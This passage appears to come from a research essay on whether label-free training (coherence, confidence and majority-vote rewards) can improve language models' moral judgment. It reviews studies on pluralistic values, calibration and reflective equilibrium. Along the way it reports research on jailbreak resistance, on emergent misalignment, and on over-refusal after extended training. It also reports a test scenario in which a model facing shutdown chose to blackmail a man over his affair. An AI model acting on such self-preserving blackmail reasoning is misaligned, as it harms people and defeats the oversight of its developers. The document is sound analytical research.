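No such check exists for conversation and safety, and the assistant's higher scores there show that its answers fit the standard built into the judge. Anthropic chose that standard, and a company with other views on when to refuse a request could have ranked the two assistants differently. Still, the result suggests that a developer who has already settled on a standard could train an assistant to meet it with far fewer human labels.

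### One method, opposed values

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to infer the views of groups with different values. One survey covered 13 countries, and another covered Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States. The model labeled claims about one group at a time as true or false, without access to the survey results. A typical claim was that most Republicans would describe men and women as "basically different" in their approach to parenting.

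Next, they put the labeled claims into a prompt as examples and asked the assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B to predict the group's answers to other questions. For comparison, they used the same claims with gold labels from the surveys. They also made a third set, as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, by randomly changing ICM's labels while keeping the number of correct ones the same.

| Examples in the prompt | Countries: accuracy (%) | US political groups: accuracy (%) |
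|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| ICM labels | 71.7 | 81.9 |
| Gold labels | 71.2 | 81.0 |

Mahbub and colleagues report that the equally accurate but less coherent labels did about eight points worse than ICM's on both surveys. Their detailed results for the countries give 67.0%, a gap of just under five points, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. The direction is well supported, since the less coherent labels did worse in 23 of 24 comparisons across six models and four datasets. A plausible reason is that coherent labels describe a recognizable point of view, mistakes included, which the assistant can extend to new questions.

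The method brought no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or US Independents, and it lowered accuracy for Brazil. Independents have less of a shared outlook to recover, and some countries may be little represented in the training text. For Nigeria, the researchers added four real survey answers to the questions where ICM's labels were least certain, and accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points to 70%. When they added answers to four randomly chosen questions instead, accuracy was 42%.

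These are factual questions about values, and a survey can check the answers. The experiment therefore shows that coherence can recover what a group believes. The results on Norm Bank and ETHICS are best understood the same way.

It also shows that coherence alone does not determine which group's outlook ICM recovers. ICM's labels were 89% accurate for Democrats and 90% accurate for Republicans. The same procedure and model therefore recovered two political outlooks that contradict each other on many questions, each coherent enough to guide predictions. The group named in the claim determined which outlook ICM found.

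Suppose most people in one country would condemn Ana and most people in another would excuse her. If the claim about her named either country, ICM might label it correctly. If it named neither, ICM would have to label it according to whichever outlook was most salient to the model. The claims in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment name no group, and their labels came largely from English speakers in a few rich countries. ICM's high agreement with those labels suggests that base models default to those people's views, probably because similar people wrote so much of the training text. Nothing in the method would reveal that its labels favored one group's views.

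### Confidence that comes from earlier training

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in *SAFETY INSTINCTS* that rewarding a model's confidence can also change its moral behavior. They studied "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick an assistant into helping with something harmful. They measured confidence by entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. In all four assistants they tested, refusals had lower entropy than harmful answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, refusals averaged 0.48 and harmful answers averaged 1.16.

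They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = -\bar{H},$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy over the tokens of an answer. The training used about 15,000 prompts and no labels. Since the most confident answers to harmful requests were usually refusals, the reward made refusals more common. Llama-3.1-8B had resisted 84.3% of jailbreak attempts before training and resisted 99.1% afterwards, while its scores on mathematics and coding rose slightly. When Shen and colleagues reversed the reward, resistance fell to 72.1%. Random rewards left it almost unchanged, at 85.2%, so the confidence signal was responsible for the gain.

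Shen and colleagues describe this as teaching models to trust their safety instincts. They explain that these instincts come from earlier training, in which developers taught the assistants to refuse harmful requests and made a small set of refusal phrases very likely. The new reward strengthened a standard that people had already trained into the models with labels and rules. If a developer had instead trained a model to help confidently with fraud, the same reward would presumably make it more likely to help.

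The reward also doesn't indicate when to stop training. Shen and colleagues stopped after 30 steps because further training added little safety and raised the risk that models would refuse harmless requests, as they occasionally did in longer runs. As with majority voting, finding the stopping point required outside tests, which depend on agreement about which requests a model should refuse. Most people agree about phishing emails, but many requests for medical or political advice are harder to classify.

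### Confident answers to contested questions

If people are divided on a moral question, a model can report the division, give a tentative view or pick a side. Canavan and colleagues tested what label-free methods do on a dataset that was half right and wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and half liberal and conservative political claims. One such claim was that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They had another model rewrite the political claims to leave out anything that could be objectively right or wrong.

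Each method gave every claim a truth score. The researchers wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones and intermediate scores for political claims, because the scores should help people tell which questions the model can answer when they can't check the answers themselves. If a claim about gun rights scored as high or low as a solution to a sum, the scores wouldn't show that difference.

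They measured success by the share of the total variation in scores that came from variation within the mathematics half:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

Here $G$ is the set of mathematics scores, $P$ is the set of political scores, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. Suppose a method gives half the mathematics solutions +1 and half −1. If it gives every political claim 0, then $\operatorname{Var}(P)$ is 0 and relative confidence is 1, the ideal. If it gives half the political claims +1 and half −1, relative confidence is 0.5, and the scores do not distinguish the two kinds of question.

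Every label-free method that Canavan and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 70B scored below 0.6, although some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the example, 0.6 corresponds to political scores of about +0.8 and −0.8, nearly as far from the middle as the mathematics scores. For example, bootstrapped prompting, their less compute-intensive substitute for ICM, separated right and wrong solutions well but also gave confident scores on politics.

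Relative confidence can also be low because a method gives every political claim the same score. If that score were +2, for example, relative confidence would be only 0.33. CCS did something like this, mostly separating the mathematics from the politics. The researchers acknowledge that such an artificial mixture makes this shortcut easy. A probe trained with labels did much better, but its labels included a target of 0.5 for every political claim, so someone had already decided which questions were contested.

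Intermediate scores are a reasonable goal for these claims, but they would be a poor rule for all moral claims. "Slavery is wrong" lacks an agreed test of correctness, just as a claim about gun rights does, yet few people would want a model to score it at 0.5. An intermediate score is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model assigns the claim an even chance of being true, estimates that people are evenly divided, or treats the claim as neither true nor false. Only the first meaning makes sense for a factual claim, such as one about a botanist's birthplace.

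Models show similar confidence when asked directly for moral advice. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 assistants 302 dilemmas that earlier researchers had designed to be ambiguous. In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill a gang's leader. They asked about each dilemma 60 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose to break the moral rule at stake. Older models were often close to an even split, while newer models from most developers usually broke the rule less than a quarter of the time.

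This firmness didn't make the models' judgments more stable. When Sauter and Schirmer stated the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced strangers with family members, most models became between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to break it. Models that had followed the rules firmly shifted about as much as those that had been undecided. People shifted by similar amounts in a small survey, and some of these details may be good reasons to change one's mind. But high agreement among repeated samples, which majority voting rewards, didn't indicate that a verdict would stay the same when the details changed.

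Comparing many samples from one model with answers from many people can be unfair to the model. If one person were asked about Ana 60 times, they would probably give the same answer nearly every time, and nobody would call that overconfidence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) partly avoids this problem because both people and models could say they were undecided about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In cases where people expressed indecision, more than 75% of the models' responses did not.

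## Does the inference from facts to ethics hold?

Label-free training has sometimes improved factual accuracy. The hope that it could also improve moral judgment depends on five premises. The target is truth in the factual case and moral rightness in the ethical one.

1. The model already represents the target better than its answers and actions reflect.
2. Some internal signal, such as confidence or coherence, tracks the target.
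3. The signal picks out the target and not a rival feature, such as popular opinion.
4. Training on the signal doesn't destroy the information it carries.
5. Developers can notice when training goes wrong.

If all five hold, developers can train on the signal and expect better answers. If any fails, training will still change the answers but may not improve them.

### Whether models know better than they act

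For facts, the first premise has good support. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Afterwards the model gave wrong answers in its own words, but still assigned more probability to the true option when choosing between a true and a false one. Results from a truthfulness probe were less clear, because it became worse at distinguishing the wrong answers from true ones as the training data got worse. What a model "really" represents therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it. This is manageable for training, because a developer needs only one measure that is more accurate than the model's own answers, and can find it using a sample of questions with known answers.

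Models also represent what people consider wrong. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, had people and models rate the morality of actions that ranged from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication. The ratings from the three open models they examined most closely correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98. Models can still act against this knowledge. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, quote typical reasoning from a fictional test scenario in which an AI system faces shutdown. The model wrote that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but decided to do it because the stakes were high.

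The first premise is plausible for ethics where nearly everyone agrees, and much less certain elsewhere. A skeptic could object that the discussion so far concerns moral opinion, which a model could predict perfectly without representing moral truth. But if there are moral truths, selling fake cancer drugs is presumably wrong, so opinion and truth should coincide on cases this extreme.

### Whether the signal tracks the right thing

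Confidence and coherence track factual truth when the model's most common answer is right, but mislead when the model has learned a popular misconception. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) compared factual and ethical questions directly. They asked nine models two-option questions, then repeated each question with a message saying that experts or most people favored one option. The message gave no reasons, so a model could resist bad advice only by relying on its own sense of the answer.

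On factual questions, strong messages led the models to correct 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandon 31.8% of their right ones. On moral questions from ETHICS, the models corrected 36.8% and abandoned 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that on facts, but not on morals, models can filter social pressure by whether it pushes them toward the right answer.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, about chance. Llama-3.1-8B also scored 50.3% here, but in the experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues the base version of the same model matched 65% of the commonsense labels in ETHICS without any help. The wording or selection of the questions may explain the low score. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, whether a message counts as helpful or misleading is effectively random, so even a model with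 firm moral views would be expected to follow both kinds equally often. The factual result isn't uniform either, since three of the nine models followed misleading messages more often than helpful ones.

Another of their comparisons depends less on the labels. When the models gave an answer more than 90% probability, misleading messages overturned it 19.3% of the time on factual questions and 41.2% of the time on moral questions. High token probability seems to be a less reliable sign of a settled answer on moral questions than on factual ones.

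Even a signal that tracks something moral might track the wrong thing. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, grammatical mistakes barely affected the models' moral ratings, which is encouraging in one respect, but the moral content of sentences did affect their grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of another about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages at 9.29. Moral goodness is evidently a salient feature for these models, so an unsupervised method might well find it.

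The most important rival to truth is popular opinion, and the two are easier to tell apart for facts than for ethics. Researchers can use TruthfulQA to test whether a method has found truth or popular belief, but to build a moral equivalent, they would first have to decide where most people are morally wrong. As a partial substitute, they could train a base model only on text from a society that accepted slavery, apply a coherence method, and check whether it labels slavery wrong. Success would be striking evidence that coherence can correct a shared moral error. But the researchers would still be using present-day opinion as the answer key, and the test would provide little evidence about errors that nearly everyone makes today.

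### Whether training preserves the signal and reveals its failures

In mathematics, developers can use known answers to detect when training on majority votes has started to do harm. Disputed ethical questions have no such check, and there are reasons to expect the training signal to deteriorate there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models consistently became less honest when trained on those of their own outputs that biased users preferred, although the data contained nothing explicitly malicious. The slant in that case came from the users' preferences, but a slant in the model's own confidence could grow in the same way.

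Models also start with a narrower range of values than people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared the values that people and models cited when judging real dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Training that rewards the most common answer would probably narrow the models' range further.

Pooling several models helps less here than it did in mathematics. A panel of different models reduced the average gap between human and model verdicts only from 25 to 22 percentage points, and the gap was still about 30 points on the most divided dilemmas. The models may be too alike to correct each other. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, the moral reasons given by leading models were more alike than those given by human annotators. On questions of duty, the principles that models and people selected overlapped by just 0.235, where 1 would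 mean identical choices.

Developers can easily notice some moral failures, such as when a model contradicts itself, changes its verdict because a character has a different name, or condemns something that everyone accepts. They have more trouble noticing a gradual shift in its verdicts on questions that divide people. The fifth premise therefore holds for the least controversial part of ethics, where developers least need a label-free method.

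### What moral confidence could be measured against

To apply calibration to a verdict on Ana's broken promise, somebody has to decide what would count as being right.

Majority opinion is the easiest standard to use, but it has at least two versions. Suppose 70% of people would excuse Ana, and a developer penalizes the model with the Brier score. If the outcome is the majority's verdict, the model avoids any penalty by stating 100% confidence that she is excused. If the outcome is the verdict of one randomly chosen person, the average penalty is 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.21, the minimum, for stating 70%. The confidence that minimizes the penalty therefore depends on which version the developer uses, and neither version measures whether Ana deserves to be excused.

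A second standard is the model's own later judgment. The developer asks the model how likely it is to keep its verdict after reading the best arguments on each side, then supplies the arguments and records whether it does. If the model keeps 80 of the 100 verdicts it gave an 80% chance of keeping, it has predicted itself well. But a model that never changes its mind can score perfectly. A change of mind isn't always an improvement either, since the messages in Kim and Flanigan's experiment contained no arguments and still overturned more than a third of the moral answers.

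Moral truth is the standard that most people would want, but it gives the developer no outcome to enter in the formula.

The choice among these standards depends on what moral statements are. A moral realist holds that some moral statements are true regardless of what anyone thinks, so only the third standard is correct. On this view, majority opinion and later reflection are evidence only to the extent that they tend toward the truth, and all five premises could hold without anyone being able to confirm it.

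A relativist holds that an action is right or wrong relative to a moral code, so a statement of confidence has to refer to one, such as "80% likely to be wrong by the standards of Ana's community". A survey of that community would be an imperfect test of this claim, because members can misapply their own code, for example by getting the facts of a case wrong. On this view, much of the inference from facts to ethics succeeds, because what a code implies is largely a factual question. However, the method gives a separate answer for each code and doesn't determine which code a model should follow.

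An expressivist holds that "It was wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe a fact. Confidence is then something like the strength or stability of that attitude, and the closest thing to a standard for checking it is later judgment. Many expressivists still say "I might be wrong", meaning roughly that they might abandon the attitude if their outlook improved. But what counts as an improvement is a moral question. For an expressivist, then, label-free training strengthens some attitudes and weakens others rather than uncovering moral answers the model already has, and the developer is responsible for which attitudes are strengthened or weakened.

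### Reflective equilibrium and coherent prejudice

Philosophers have long had a method for improving moral views without an answer key, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with considered judgments, made when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. They look for principles that would explain those judgments, and where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until they all fit together. For instance, someone who excuses Ana but also believes that family promises come before work has to give up that verdict or make an exception for sick colleagues.

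In the narrow form of the method, a person uses principles only to make their existing views more consistent. In the wide form, which Rawls and Norman Daniels defended, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and may change their views completely. ICM, the coherence algorithm, is closer to the narrow form. It adjusts verdicts until they fit together, but it doesn't state principles or consider arguments.

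Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* sets out several critics' arguments that coherence alone can't justify a moral view. Richard Brandt held that firm conviction makes a moral belief no better than a fiction, and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. He wrote that the method may be "no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices". R. M. Hare argued that a theory tested against people's moral judgments is a theory of what people think they ought to do, which belongs to anthropology. A high score on ETHICS fits his description, since the benchmark tests a model against people's moral judgments.

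Peter Singer imagined two societies that start from different considered judgments and arrive at different moral theories, each valid by its own standards. One society might hold that a promise binds unless someone would otherwise come to serious harm, and another that a promise gives way whenever breaking it does more good than keeping it. Under the first rule, Ana was wrong to break her promise because her colleague could have gone home without a replacement, but under the second, breaking it was acceptable if her brother could take a taxi. Either rule could be used to label thousands of cases consistently, and anyone who had seen enough of the labels could predict the rest. If a model could predict both sets of labels equally well, ICM would have no basis for choosing between them. If one pattern appeared slightly more often in the training text, that alone could decide the result.

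Daniels replied that wide reflective equilibrium requires more than a fit between judgments and principles. The background theories must also support the principles on grounds partly independent of the judgments that the principles were built to match. Evidence about how broken promises affect trust could provide that support, since it doesn't come from anyone's verdict on Ana. Independence is harder to achieve for a language model because its moral judgments, principles and background theories all come from the same body of text. A developer could still bring in outside evidence on the factual parts.

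This reply weakens Brandt's objection, but people who consider all the same evidence might still settle on two different codes. Defenders of the method can accept this. Daniels's earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* treats coherence as an account of when a moral view is justified, and contrasts that with an account of truth. Training labels need to be true, not just justified, because the training step treats them as correct.

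Ronald Dworkin suggested that people who act together need a consistent set of principles for their public decisions, whether or not those principles describe a moral reality. He called this the constructive model. By the same reasoning, an assistant that advises millions of people should treat similar cases alike. This is a good reason to train for moral coherence, but it would apply equally to an assistant with a consistent but bad moral code.

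Rawls proposed setting aside judgments that a person holds with little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection involving someone with far-right commitments who is also hesitantly drawn to equality and liberty. Discarding the hesitant judgments at the start would remove what might have changed that person's mind. Rewarding a model's most confident answers also discards hesitant judgments, and repeated training makes them steadily harder to recover.

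### The checkable parts of a moral question

Moral questions can be checked to some extent. One example is the ETHICS item about whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbor's dog expired meat.

Much of what matters here can be checked. A vet could say whether meat of that age was likely to make a dog ill, and the neighbor could say whether they had agreed to it. The item omits both facts, as well as whether the person knew the meat was out of date. An unqualified verdict from a model therefore depends on guesses about the circumstances as well as ethical judgment.

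Comparisons with similar cases can test another part. The verdict shouldn't depend on the dog's name or on whether the sentence is active or passive. If a model rates feeding the meat to the neighbor's dog as wrong but feeding it to the neighbor's cat at the same risk as acceptable, the difference needs an explanation. It would also be inconsistent for the model to output that nobody should knowingly endanger another person's pet, that this person did so, and that the act was harmless fun. These tests find mistakes but don't show which of the conflicting verdicts is wrong. They also require some moral judgment about which differences matter, though few people would think the dog's name does.

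Answering these questions still leaves a value judgment to make. People can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much a small risk to a dog matters, whether wanting to avoid waste is any excuse, and how serious an act must be to count as "clearly" wrong.

Philosophers draw a matching distinction between two kinds of doubt. As *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) explains, a person can be uncertain about the facts of a situation or about the relevant moral principle. The two can be separated in a calculation. Let $H$ be the claim that the meat was likely to harm the dog. Then

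$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(H)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid H) + P(\text{not } H)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{not } H).$$

Suppose a model gives $H$ a probability of 0.8, and considers the act wrong with probability 0.95 if the meat was harmful and 0.30 if it was safe. Its overall confidence that the act was wrong is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82. If a vet then says the meat was safe, that confidence falls to 0.30, although the model's values haven't changed. Developers can calibrate the 0.8 by checking many such claims against veterinary evidence, but they have no comparable way to calibrate the 0.95 or the 0.30.

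This is the best support for the inference from facts to ethics. Where a bad moral verdict rests on a factual mistake, training for factual accuracy should improve the verdict without any theory of moral truth. How much this would help depends on how many moral errors have factual causes, which probably varies widely by topic. Rewarding only the checkable parts is also risky. Models rewarded for supported claims padded their biographies with safe facts, and a model under a similar reward might answer the question about the dog with a page on food poisoning and no verdict.

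### Four predictions

The record on facts suggests what label-free training would do to moral judgment. Researchers have tested only some of these predictions.

| Finding about facts | Prediction for ethics | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training helps where the model's usual answer is right | Gains where moral consensus is strong | Supported on filtered benchmarks (Alizadeh and colleagues), without a comparison on disputed cases |
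| Confidence stays high where knowledge runs out | Overconfidence where people disagree | Supported for label-free scoring (Canavan and colleagues) and for ordinary assistants (*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*), but not tested after repeated training |
| Rewards for avoiding errors lead models to say less | Vaguer moral verdicts | No direct test |
| Methods follow the most salient feature | Drift toward the most salient opinion | Supported for political statements (Canavan and colleagues), but not tested over repeated training on moral cases |

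Memorization is unlikely to explain the difference between agreed and disputed cases in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. The researchers took dilemmas from a Reddit forum, had a model retell each one, and kept only the 7.2% that the model never recognized as coming from that forum.

The second and third predictions don't conflict, because they apply to different rewards. Majority voting and confidence rewards favor a firm verdict, whatever the question, while a reward that penalizes any objectionable statement favors "it depends on the circumstances". To test the third prediction, researchers could reward a model only when no judge objects to its moral advice, then count how many of its answers still recommend something. Vagueness would be hard to distinguish from proper humility in a single answer, so a better test would be whether the model became equally vague about Ana and about slavery.

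The fourth prediction is the most worrying for a developer, because verdicts that became more coherent and more confident would look like success.

### Whether training on checkable tasks carries over

Even if no label-free score works for moral questions, training a model on questions with checkable answers might improve its wider behavior. Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward*, 2026) studied this kind of transfer to conversation. They trained the same small base model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts in each run, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. In their two conversation tests, a language model compared the trained model's answers to open-ended requests with a reference model's.

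| Training | Mathematics (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Conversation, scored by a model of human preferences | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checked answers improved conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. Part of the gain from checked answers may have come from teaching a base model to answer requests at all. A model trained with the same kind of checker on 46 times as many questions did no better, scoring 30.3% on AlpacaEval. In contrast, training on conversation improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. None of the tests measured factual honesty or ethics, but they suggest that rewarding correct answers improves only some of the qualities that make an open-ended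 answer good.

Kutasov and colleagues measured ethical conduct directly, but their training data was also about ethics. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to do something similar reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, worked as well as the largest set of direct examples and led to better behavior in a separate, broader audit.

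The advice was effective because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. People had written the constitution, though they didn't have to label each answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ethical reasoning transfers from advice to action, but no evidence that factual training would have the same effect. If reasons matter this much, rewarding a model only for true claims may leave out what made the advice work.

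The closest evidence on factual training comes from studies that made models worse. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to mathematics problems, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions ranged from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. Models trained on correct answers stayed at the original rate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice caused broad misbehavior, while training it on correct advice did not. It also found that training on 200 harmless examples removed the misbehavior caused by training on insecure code. True answers can apparently prevent or repair this kind of damage, but neither study found that they made an undamaged model behave better. The original rate of bad answers was probably too low to improve much.

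The damage seems to depend on what the model believes. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models false versions of twelve recent facts. The more strongly a model still represented the true version afterwards, the more it misbehaved on unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions. When the training text described a world in which the false claim was true, the models came to believe it more and misbehaved less in 11 of the 12 cases. A filter for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset.

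This is a concern for scoring against documents, because an error in a document can lead the reward to favor a statement the model believes is false. A few such errors among thousands of true claims may do no harm, but the experiment didn't test such a mixture. Scores based on the model's own confidence should carry less of this risk, because they mostly reward what the model already believes.

Making a model more truthful can also make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3-8B to make it hallucinate less. At one setting, its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 20.2%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety test rose from 0.8% to 27.9%. The researchers traced this to parts of the model that contribute both to false statements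 and to refusals. A gentler setting changed neither rate much.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Training on risky financial advice had raised a larger Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting its activations toward honesty, measured by whether its statements matched its beliefs, reduced the rate to between 21% and 24%. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but this one aimed at honesty and the other at accuracy, which may well affect conduct differently. Both changed the activations of models that were already trained, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

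Learning from easy facts can transfer to harder judgments, within limits. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. Although its training data included no command sequences, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 67% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model. But on political statements, the same kind of probe had the same problems as the label-free methods.

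None of these experiments trained a model to be accurate or calibrated about facts and then tested its moral judgment. Damani and colleagues' method, which rewards both correct answers and calibrated confidence, would make such a test fairly easy. Researchers could train one copy of a model on factual questions with that reward and another with a reward for correctness alone, then ask both about moral dilemmas that neither had seen. If calibration carries over, the first copy should be less confident than the second about dilemmas that divide people, but not about clear cases like selling fake cancer drugs. If it were less confident about both kinds of case, that would show only that it had learned to sound less sure.
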